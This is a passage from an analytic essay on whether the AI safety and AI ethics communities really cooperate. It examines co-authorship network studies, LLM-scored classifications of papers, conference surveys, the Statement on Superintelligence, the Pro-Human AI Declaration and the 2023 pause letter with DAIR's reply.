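The 83.1 per cent also needs a baseline, since some collaborators would come from the same field even if nobody cared about fields. Take the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, and suppose that any two of them are equally likely to be linked. The number of possible pairs is

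- within safety: 1,233 × 1,232 / 2 = 759,528
- within ethics: 1,003 × 1,002 / 2 = 502,503
- across the fields: 1,233 × 1,003 = 1,236,699

Of the 2,498,730 possible pairs, 1,262,031 (50.5 per cent) are within a field. A looser sorting rule would hardly change this share, because even a 60–40 split between the fields gives only 52 per cent. Cross-field links make up 16.9 per cent of all links, about a third of the roughly 49.5 per cent that random mixing would produce.

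That is a large gap, but hostility or indifference between the communities need not explain all of it. The baseline does not account for mixed authors, or for people's tendency to write with colleagues in the same laboratory, country and speciality. A specialist in reinforcement learning and a labour lawyer would seldom write together even if nobody had ever quarrelled about AI risk. Nor does the baseline allow for links arriving in batches, since one paper with ten authors creates 45 of them. Roytburg and Miller addressed part of this by comparing their network with 1,000 versions in which they shuffled the authors' labels, and with others in which they rewired the links but kept each author's number of links the same. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either set.

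Neither comparison removes a circularity in the method. The papers that link two authors also help determine their labels, so two people who wrote all their papers together always get the same label. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in similarity, which makes the real network look more segregated by comparison. A fairer test would label each member of a pair using only papers the other did not write.

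The keywords are a rough guide to who belongs to which community. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper on explaining loan refusals could count as safety research because of one word. Roytburg and Miller tested the lists on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The lists identified 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics, so they added the language model. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. They were checking only whether a paper belonged in the collection, and the keywords still determined its field.

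The study therefore measures homophily among people grouped by the topics they write about, which reflects the two communities only indirectly. It also excludes preprints, where much safety research appears. Because it pools six years of papers, it cannot show whether contact grew or shrank after the public quarrels of 2023.

### Whether a few people hold the network together

Authors who have never met may be connected through co-authors. If Ana has written with Ben and Ben with Chloe, then Ben is on the shortest path between Ana and Chloe. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors and found that 88.1 per cent passed through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors, about 228 people. Their abstract says 5 per cent of papers, but the results concern authors. They conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile and depends on a few authors who connect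 the two.

The study's comparison networks weaken this conclusion. The study removed the best-connected authors in stages and measured how much of the cross-field traffic still passed through the top 5 per cent.

| Authors removed | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled so that they mean nothing, the top authors still carry almost as much of the traffic. Most of the concentration must therefore come from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect many others. Their share also does not fall faster in the real network than in the artificial ones, contrary to what Roytburg and Miller say.

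The removals had a clearer effect on homophily, which rose from 83.1 to 85.8 per cent without the top 100 authors and to 90.7 per cent without the top 400. Well-connected people seem to account for a disproportionate number of the links between the fields. But this group is not very small, since 400 authors are nearly 9 per cent of the network.

Roytburg and Miller also report the share of author pairs connected by a chain of at most five links. The share is 16.9 per cent for safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled, which they take as evidence that something impedes contact. It is 23.6 per cent for safety–safety pairs but only 15.0 per cent for ethics–ethics pairs, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five links of a randomly chosen safety author than of another ethics author. The safety literature appears fairly well connected and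 the ethics literature more scattered, and part of the distance between the fields reflects the distance among ethics authors. With chains of up to seven links, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field is no longer significant.

### Papers that discuss the other field

Researchers can take a neighbouring field seriously without writing papers with its members. To look for this kind of engagement, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, all retrieved by 9 July 2025. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4.

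The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. A paper that cites the other field in passing gets a 2, and one that makes its arguments a major thread gets a 3. The integration score measures how far a paper brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. To get a 3, it has to argue explicitly that those concerns are connected. Counting 3 and above as high gives four modes of engagement:

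| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement | Compartmentalized coexistence |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation | Critical bridging |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways people can deal with tensions between the communities. In radical confrontation, one side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, researchers refuse to address the tensions, for example by dismissing them as community drama that distracts from technical work. In compartmentalized coexistence, the groups share conferences and documents but pursue their own agendas and avoid hard questions. In critical bridging, the groups work together on a problem and state openly what they still dispute.

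They see some use in all four approaches. Confrontation can expose who decides what counts as serious work, disengagement can protect a research project from political fights, and coexistence can present regulators with a united front. They favour critical bridging, but only for research problems. They leave it to sociologists and anthropologists to say whether the communities or their philosophies could or should be brought together.

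Nineteen papers had no full text available. The other 3,536 divided as follows.

| Mode | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

Of all the papers, 95.4 per cent are classed as disengaged from the other field. Among the rest, ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control assume a competence that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers are about twice as likely to be classed as coexistence and nearly twice as likely to bridge the two fields. These differences are all statistically significant, but the numbers are small, with only six safety papers classed as confrontational.

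Safety papers also mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety. Sixty per cent of safety papers never refer to the other field, compared with 75 per cent of ethics papers. Most of the papers that do refer to the other field still count as disengaged. This group makes up 34 per cent of all safety papers and 21 per cent of all ethics papers.

### What counts as refusing to engage

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores can only detect an absence of discussion. A paper on how a robot copes with a noisy camera has no particular reason to mention hiring discrimination, so leaving it out is not a refusal. Under the instructions given to the language model, a paper can use the other field's methods or topics and still get the lowest engagement score. The 95.4 per cent therefore includes people who avoid the dispute, people who have never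 heard of it, and people who borrow from the other side without discussing it. The figure also lacks a comparison, because nobody has measured how many cryptography papers, for example, discuss the positions of privacy lawyers. Five per cent might be normal for neighbouring fields.

The other modes have a similar problem. Any paper that discusses the other field at length without combining the two sets of concerns falls under radical confrontation, even if its objection is polite and well supported. A paper that shows how a problem belongs to both ethics and safety falls under compartmentalized coexistence if it contains little about the other field's positions. Such a paper may be better joint work than one that discusses the divide at length. The 72 coexistence papers are therefore poor evidence that researchers invoke each other's concerns as cover.

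The scores are also uncertain. To check them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 drawn at random from the disengaged ones. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own score if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These final figures indicate substantial agreement, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had seen the model's answers by then, so the earlier figures are a better guide to how closely independent readers would agree.

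A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out many missed papers. Even if all 100 had been classified correctly, up to 3 per cent of the disengaged papers, or about 100, could be misclassified, which would increase the 163 papers in the rare modes by more than half. Disengagement would still be above 92 per cent, so the records still wouldn't show much contact between the fields, but the exact split between the rare modes is less certain.

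### Shared vocabulary among critics and collaborators

The 163 engaged or integrated papers are more direct evidence on whether shared vocabulary comes with shared work. Papers that confront the other field use about as much of its vocabulary as papers that build on it. In ethics papers, the share of risk and remedy categories that come from the safety field's list is 17 per cent for disengaged papers, 33 to 39 per cent for integrated ones and 30 per cent for confrontational ones. In safety papers, the share from the ethics field's list is 28 per cent for disengaged papers, 56 to 61 per cent for integrated ones and 57 per cent for confrontational ones.

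Contact is also confined to values and governance, while engineering work continues separately. About a fifth of disengaged papers are about making systems robust, including against attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers are. Even bridging papers may focus on different subjects depending on which field they come from. Of the 38 from the safety side, 13 discuss public oversight, such as audits and incident reports, compared with only one of the 21 from the ethics side.

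Another of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's results seems to point to wide agreement. They used a second language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to identify the risks and remedies that these 163 papers discuss and record each paper's stance on each one. Of 1,254 recorded stances, 70.89 per cent endorsed the risk or remedy, 26.32 per cent accepted it with conditions, and 1.36 per cent contested it.

But the model coded only 17 of the 1,254 stances (1.36 per cent) as contested, and the confrontational group contains 32 papers. At least 15 papers that supposedly reject the other field's framing therefore have no contested stance recorded. The most likely explanation is that the model mostly recorded what each paper proposes. For example, a paper that calls talk of extinction a distraction and recommends audits may have been recorded only as endorsing audits. The model was instructed to include whatever a paper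 argues against, but nobody compared its coding with a human reader's. The low rate of contested stances is therefore weak evidence that the fields agree.

### A conference for both communities

If separate venues keep the communities apart, the joint conferences of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI should help. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference, in 2026.

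The conference programme covered both sets of concerns. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session on AI, human values and social norms, with presentations on a human rights index and a democratic values index. *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26* (Werner, 2026) announces a full-day governance workshop called "Who Watches the Watchers?" Roytburg and Miller, who presented their network study at the conference, praise the association but point out that calls for papers in the field, including its own, still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They suggest joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides.

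Some participants were disappointed too. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruited mainly through the conference. The study was about research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments on how people use AI, and why AI safety and ethics researchers do so little of it. Interviewees valued the cross-disciplinary venue but felt it leaned towards safety. One said "the safety groups have money and presence". Another found the attempts to bridge the fields superficial and said they "didn't quite work this year". These are a few people's impressions, but they match Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's description of coexistence better than the 72 papers do.

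The survey also helps explain why people who agree on a risk may not work on it together. Respondents from different disciplines rated the danger similarly in four scenarios, including biased decisions and human extinction. They differed more over what counts as useful evidence. Technical researchers, a category that includes people who work on alignment and interpretability, saw less advantage in human studies than social scientists and empirical ethics researchers did. They also collaborated significantly less outside their own area.

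Money and time also affect whether researchers can collaborate across the two communities. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. A student whose supervisor cares only about benchmarks may want to work with an ethics researcher but have no way to do so.

Bo and colleagues asked respondents about their disciplines rather than which of the two communities they belonged to, and 77 of the 93 named more than one research area, so the results describe the communities only roughly. People who attend a conference on both safe and ethical AI are probably more willing than most to work with the other community. If technical researchers collaborate little even in this sample, those who did not attend may well collaborate less.

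### Agreement without joint papers

Rare co-authorship does not show that agreement between the communities is superficial. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher can both back the password-reporting bill without writing a paper together. They may do more good separately, if one documents the victims and the other studies the agents. Campaigners and policy staff, who do much of the work on joint statements, rarely publish at these conferences. The records stop in 2025, so they exclude any research that came out of the 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration.

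More co-authorship would not prove deep agreement either. If twenty ethics researchers wrote a report's chapter on bias and twenty safety researchers wrote its chapter on loss of control, the report would add 400 cross-field links to the co-authorship network without anyone having to settle a disagreement.

Because joint work between the two fields is rare, its absence after a shared statement is only weak evidence that the signatories' motives were strategic. Suppose that 5 per cent of sincere pairs of signatories from the two fields publish something together within two years, compared with 1 per cent of pairs who signed only for the standing it gave them. These numbers are invented, but the first is consistent with how rare contact is. Someone who thinks the two motives equally likely should raise the probability of the strategic motive only from 50 to 51 per cent if she finds no joint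 paper (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95)), but should raise the probability of sincerity from 50 to 83 per cent if she finds one (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01)).

A better test would start with the signatories instead of the whole literature. A researcher could take pairs from different fields who signed the same statement, match them with similar pairs who did not, and compare how often the pairs in each group worked together before and after the statement. The researcher would also have to read what the signatories wrote separately, to see whether they had come to define the risk in the same way.

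## What partners gain from signing joint statements

The two communities rarely do research together, so most people who sign a joint statement probably want something other than a research partner. They may want the proposed policy, or to be seen alongside the other signatories. Critics who call convergence strategic think the second motive usually dominates. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit on the AI safety side, has organised two broad statements that can be used to test this view: the Statement on Superintelligence (2025) and the Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026).

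### How the exchange works

A safety organisation that wants Congress to stop companies from building AI systems that nobody can control may have donors, staff and some famous scientists, but few members, and its opponents may dismiss its staff as doomsayers. It therefore looks for partners who have what it lacks. A teachers' union has members all over the country. Parents whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot have a moral standing that the organisation can't get from forecasts. A conservative broadcaster's support makes it awkward for Republicans to call the idea left-wing.

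Each partner asks for something in return for signing, perhaps a sentence about jobs or children. The organisation behind the statement writes a text that every partner can defend to its own supporters, and pays for the meeting and the publicity. Once all the partners have signed, each can name the others to officials who would not have listened to it alone.

| Partner | Brings | Receives |
|---|---|---|
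| AI scientists | Technical authority | An audience outside research |
| AI ethics researchers, victims' groups | Moral standing on present harms | Publicity, richer allies |
| Unions and churches | Members | Expert backing for their worries |
| Politicians and broadcasters | Cross-party cover, access to officials | A popular cause |
| The organiser | Money, staff, a venue | Proof that its concern is not a fringe one |

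The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, using names in this way. He called AI "the only issue" on which Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. The newspaper added that such allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

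A simple inequality shows why vague text makes the exchange cheaper. A partner signs if

G + pV > C

where G is the standing it gains by signing, V is what the policy is worth to it, p is how much its signature raises the policy's chances, and C is the cost of signing, such as angry members or donors. Say that G is 3 for a free-market think tank. A text that forbids companies to replace workers might cost it 5, so it would sign only if pV were more than 2, which means that it must care about the policy. A text that asks companies to share the benefits of AI "broadly" might cost it only 1, and then it would sign even if the policy were worth nothing to it.

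Vague text also lowers p, the chance that the policy is enacted, because legislators cannot enact text that doesn't specify what to forbid. This matters to partners who want the policy, but hardly at all to those who want the standing. When the gain in standing, G, alone exceeds the drawbacks of signing, C, both sincere and indifferent partners sign, so an outsider learns very little from a signature about what that partner wants.

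### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute launched its statement on 22 October 2025, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported it that day. The institute's own announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is now dated 27 March 2026. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

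The first signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, Bannon and Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. They also included a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two American evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry. Few of the people named in the announcement work in AI ethics, so the statement is better evidence about political alliances than about the two research communities.

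The statement leaves nearly every important term open to interpretation. It does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus, how many dissenters would prevent one, or how public buy-in would be measured, although the institute released a poll with it in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. It also does not say who would enforce it, or how an official could tell that a company training an ordinary model had begun to develop superintelligence. The definition of superintelligence varies too. In the announcement, it outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while in the text that introduces the statement it does so "significantly" and on "essentially all" of them, so a system could meet the first definition years before the second.

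The signatories' comments, which Hardin collects, show how much people can disagree and still sign the same statement. Bengio wants scientists to find out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, calls creating such machines immoral and completely unnecessary. Presumably Bengio would lift the prohibition once the two conditions are met and Moore would not. Russell says the statement is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says experts want to ban superintelligence. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt thinks that when companies say "superintelligence", they mean products that imitate humans, groom children and make money from advertisements. Still, none of the five wants companies to build superintelligence now.

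The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes mostly from the safety side, signed the statement and defended its lack of a specific policy in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He argues that the statement creates common knowledge and that somebody can work out the policy afterwards. Common knowledge exists when people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A senator who privately fears superintelligence may keep quiet as long as she thinks she is alone. With a public list of 32,214 names, the total when Mowshowitz wrote, she can see that others share her fear, and her colleagues know that she can see it.

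Mowshowitz also gives a tactical reason to avoid detail. The institute's 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and he thinks opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause. By his reasoning, a drafter may keep a statement vague to protect it from opponents, even if the signatories have no disagreement to hide.

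Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, objected that any workable version of the statement "would not feel nice to sign". He feared that governments would need a global body with almost unchecked power to stop everyone from building superintelligence. The condition about safety also worried him, because he could not see how researchers could establish that superintelligence is safe if nobody may do the research. He said he would have kept silent about a call never to build it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he assumed the condition was meant to win over people like Ball.

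Tegmark replied to Ball that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The comparison supports his point that a demand may come before its definitions. But campaigners against child labour could point to existing cases, such as an eight-year-old girl in a cotton mill, that any reasonable definition would cover. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so each reader has to imagine it, and Gordon-Levitt and Bengio seem to have imagined different things. The statement therefore creates less common knowledge than Mowshowitz suggests. A senator can infer from the list of signatories that many prominent people oppose a rush to build superintelligence, but not that they would support any particular bill.

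### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The second statement is much longer, and the people behind it had met in person. About 90 people gathered in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026, according to a news report excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials and progressive organisers, and none had known who else was coming. The report puts the meeting in early January, but the declaration is dated 26 to 28 January. The organisers deliberately kept the AI industry out, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*. Joe Allen, a co-founder of the conservative group Humans First, was surprised by the range of people in the room but said they quickly agreed on the core safety concerns.

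The institute published the result on 4 March. Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026) lists supporters including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the progressive group Public Citizen. Bannon, Beck, Nader, Rice, Bengio and Russell also signed, as did Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a long-standing critic of the technology industry's power, whose work belongs with AI ethics. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) currently lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations.

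News reports disagree about the number of principles. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives 34, but the published text has 33, under five themes: human control (seven), concentration of power (six), the human experience (seven), agency and liberty (six), and the accountability of companies (seven). A count by subject gives a better idea of whose concerns the text includes. In the table below, the first column of numbers counts principles that address a subject directly, and the second adds doubtful cases. One principle can count towards two subjects.

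| Subject | Direct | With doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 6 | 7 |
| Concentrated power | 4 | 7 |
| Children | 2 | 3 |
| Labour | 1 | 2 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0 |

The six principles on loss of control call for human control, systems that people can understand and override, no race to superintelligence, an off-switch for powerful systems, no systems designed to copy themselves or resist shutdown, and independent oversight of highly autonomous systems. A seventh, which may not belong in this group, warns against locking society into one future. The four on power oppose monopolies, bailouts and exemptions for AI companies, corporate influence over regulators, and major social changes without democratic support. Two principles protect children, and a third would punish executives for certain systems aimed at children or for catastrophic harm. The other 17 are mostly about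 liability, honesty, addiction and privacy.

Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) mentions labour directly in one principle, which requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming "work, society, and civic life". A principle that the benefits of AI should be shared broadly may also count. The declaration's plainest statement on jobs, that companies are racing to replace humans in most of them, is in the preamble. In the original version, only the institute signs the preamble, and the other signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles.

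The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, apparently thought this was not enough. It supported the spirit of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* but published a supplement the same day, which appears below the text on the declaration's website. In it, the institute insists that work must be "central to any policy debate around AI" and that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable. It lists eight policies, including more opportunities for collective bargaining, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research. A right to bargain could help a worker whose employer plans to replace her, while the declaration offers her only the principle that the public should have a say.

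The omission of discrimination is more surprising, because the statement unites present and future concerns. None of the 33 principles mentions bias, fairness or equal treatment, and the page's only reference to discriminatory outcomes is in the union supplement. If a hiring system rejected someone because of her race, she could still benefit from the principles on liability and on finding out why a system caused harm. People in AI ethics thus got much of what they want on accountability but nothing explicit on fairness, their other main subject. One plausible reason is that American conservatives and progressives disagree bitterly about what counts as discrimination, so any sentence on it would have made somebody less willing to sign.

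### What the signatories did next

On 9 March, five days after publishing the declaration, the institute announced a project with Florida's state agencies to produce training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions, the chatbots that people use as friends or partners. The project gave the institute access to Ron DeSantis, the state's Republican governor. It is also practical work on a present harm, which critics might have expected the institute to lose interest in once it had the signatures.

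The conservative signatories acted together in May, when Humans First wrote to President Trump asking him to require safety testing of the most capable AI models before release. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that Bannon, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies signed the letter. SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* quotes its demand for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval". This demand goes further than officials sympathetic to testing had supported, and it goes against Trump's general policy of leaving companies alone.

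The campaigning group Ekō took the declaration to a different audience with the petition in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The petition presents the declaration as a stand against billionaires "like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and complains of rising energy and healthcare bills, which none of the 33 principles mentions. There is now also a standing organisation, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which claims more than 50 member organisations and has a workstream for coordinating policy at state, federal and international level. Its steering committee includes no union, church or conservative group, and consists of the Future of Life Institute, the Canadian research institute Mila, the Omidyar Network, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact.

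In September the institute brought nearly 300 people to Washington for a "Pro-Human Assembly", where Sanders and Bannon made the joint call described earlier. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (WKAR, 2026) found little sign that the two agreed on regulation. Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, which is stricter than the declaration's conditional prohibition. Bannon told the audience "We're not doomers" and demanded that AI laboratories send their Chinese staff home. A month later Humans First published its own "America First" platform, whose proposals include export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

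### Testing for a mainly strategic agreement

If partners sign mainly to gain standing, some demands in the shared text should be missing from their later lobbying. The best test is whether they lobby for demands that matter more to another partner, since any group will lobby for its own cause. In the Florida project, a safety organisation is working on children's issues, and in the Humans First letter, a conservative group addresses dangerous capabilities, so neither subject has been dropped. Labour demands have fared worse, since none of the joint actions above is mainly about jobs and the detailed demands remain in the unions' own supplement. But only months have passed since the signing, and no single letter could cover 33 demands.

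A strategic text should also be vague where the partners disagree, and the declaration fits this fairly well. It calls for broadly shared prosperity but does not say whether through wages, taxes or ownership, and a socialist and a free-market conservative would disagree about that. It does not mention China, on which Sanders and Bannon want opposite things. It is quite exact, however, about legal personhood for AI systems, the labelling of AI-generated content, and people's right to delete their personal data, and few of the signatories would oppose its positions on these. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative columnist describes the same pattern in his own agreement with Sanders. He shares nearly all of Sanders's fears, suspects that they would quickly disagree on solutions, and notes that Sanders's call for Congress to act contains no real policy.

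The fit is not perfect, because some of the vaguest principles, such as the one that AI developers should prioritise "solving real problems", cover uncontroversial topics. The drafters may simply have written loosely because they had such a varied group to satisfy.

Finally, a superficial or strategic agreement should be easy to leave. People endorse the declaration by filling in a short form, and they promise no money or votes. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and then started an AI company. This is weak evidence of insincerity by itself, however, because even sincere signatories could leave nearly any petition as easily. The risks of joining are more informative. A Republican activist who appears with Sanders gives her rivals a photograph to use against her, so she probably wants something from the alliance that she could not get more safely elsewhere, though that could still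 be publicity.

The main rival explanation is that the partners do agree on a narrow point, roughly that companies should not decide by themselves whether a very powerful AI system is safe enough to build or release. If so, the signatories should make the same demand when they act separately and have no partner to impress, and they do. The declaration requires independent oversight instead of "industry self-regulation". The Humans First letter, addressed to a Republican president by conservatives, says that companies cannot police themselves. Sanders's proposed ban would take one such decision away from companies. The secrecy of the New Orleans meeting also slightly favours this explanation, since people who did not know who else was coming could not have come for the prestige of the other guests.

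Narrow agreement explains the joint demands about testing and superintelligence better than the idea that the partners were lending each other standing, but that idea better explains the declaration's length and its single sentence on work. A legislator would be wise to treat the 908 names as support for outside control of powerful systems and to ask the signatories again about everything else.

### Whether AI companies warn of danger for gain

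Critics make a related charge against AI companies, whose leaders have also signed warnings. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business, is on the declaration's current list of signatories, although the organisers kept industry out of the drafting. If the companies gain from such warnings, AI ethics researchers who sign alongside them may be giving credibility to the firms they criticise.

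Alexander distinguishes three versions of the charge. In the first, warnings of danger serve as advertising, because they imply that a product powerful enough to kill everyone is also capable enough for routine office work. In the second, talk of extinction takes up newspaper space that would otherwise go to plagiarism or water use. In the third, regulatory capture, companies eliminate competitors by persuading the government that only a few large firms can be trusted with AI.

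Alexander rejects all three. Besides the survey of AI researchers discussed earlier, he points to people who gave warnings with no company to promote or at financial risk to themselves. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Bengio was at a university when he began campaigning. Alexander also describes Hinton as independent, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. Yann LeCun runs an AI company valued at $3 billion and says he is not worried, so commercial interest does not reliably lead people to give warnings.

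Alexander also shows that some of the warnings are older than OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long recorded debate with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the danger. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he hoped rival laboratories could be made to cooperate on safety. An adviser he had hired proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. By the adviser's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors, which suggests that the proposal was not a plan to profit from fear.

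This evidence is strong against the idea that Amodei invented his fears to sell a product, but weaker against the charge of regulatory capture. Someone can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also favour rules that his firm can afford and a smaller rival cannot. He may even favour them because he trusts his firm more than the rival. Critics of capture should look at the remedy a company proposes and who would pay for it, whether or not they think its warning is sincere.

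In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball makes a subtler charge that most of Alexander's reply does not address. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose technology nobody else can understand. On this view, the claim that AI is terribly dangerous flatters its makers, because the danger comes from their special genius. Ball thinks they now seem to believe the myth themselves. Proof that Amodei has been sincere since 2013 does not answer this, because Ball is criticizing the framing and the journalists who defer to it.

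Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story is harder to defend. He himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man was selling AI. The companies may have amplified a fear that philosophers and academics had already spread. If so, the arguments for that fear deserve an answer on their merits, even if companies have profited from repeating them.

People who warn of extinction could be sincere and mistaken, though much of the dispute assumes they are either truthful and right or dishonest and wrong. People who regard AI as a normal technology can accept that every resignation on Alexander's list was sincere and still think that the warnings exaggerate the danger and lead to bad policy. Giving up $2 million is good evidence that Kokotajlo believes what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have made greater sacrifices for false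 beliefs. If a warning is sincere, a critic can't dismiss it by exposing its motive and has to show which step in the argument fails.

Signatories of joint statements can likewise gain from signing and still care about the policy. In the inequality above, a large G means that a partner had a reason to sign besides the policy, but V may also be large. Many organisations campaign on an issue because their members care about it and reward them for doing so. Observers can separate the two motives only when they conflict. It would be good evidence of sincerity if a company leader supported a safety rule that cost his own firm more than it cost rivals, or if a union spent money on a campaign about loss of control while its members were asking for help with layoffs.

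## The claim that joint agendas displace present harms

A group can sign a joint statement sincerely and still be worse off if the shared agenda puts its partner's concerns first. AI ethics researchers made this complaint in March 2023 about a letter from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for laboratories and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety protocols, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly.

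The letter raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as losing control of civilisation, though people mostly remember it for the last of these. It also called for watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits and liability for harm that AI causes. Its evidence of AI's risks included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors.

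The paper's authors did not welcome the citation. They replied on 31 March on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. DAIR (2023) agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. The authors listed harms they thought the letter ignored, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, co-author Margaret Mitchell added that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter "asserts a set of priorities" that suits the Future of Life Institute's supporters.

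| | Pause letter | DAIR's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | Much the same, so that people always know what is synthetic |
| Responsibility | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders answer for what their products generate |
| Openness | Outside audits and certification | Disclosure of training data and model designs |
| Who decides | Regulators and independent experts | People whom AI affects most, such as gig workers and artists |
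| New systems | A six-month pause | Rules against exploitative practices, with no request for a pause |

DAIR had reason to support several of the policies the letter proposed. It overstated its case when it wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since the letter called for watermarks, which are a remedy for undisclosed synthetic media. But DAIR was right that the letter put present harms second. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the pause would not have affected systems already on the market, so a worker traumatised by filtering a chatbot's output would have kept doing the same job. The letter requested public money for only one kind of research, technical AI safety.

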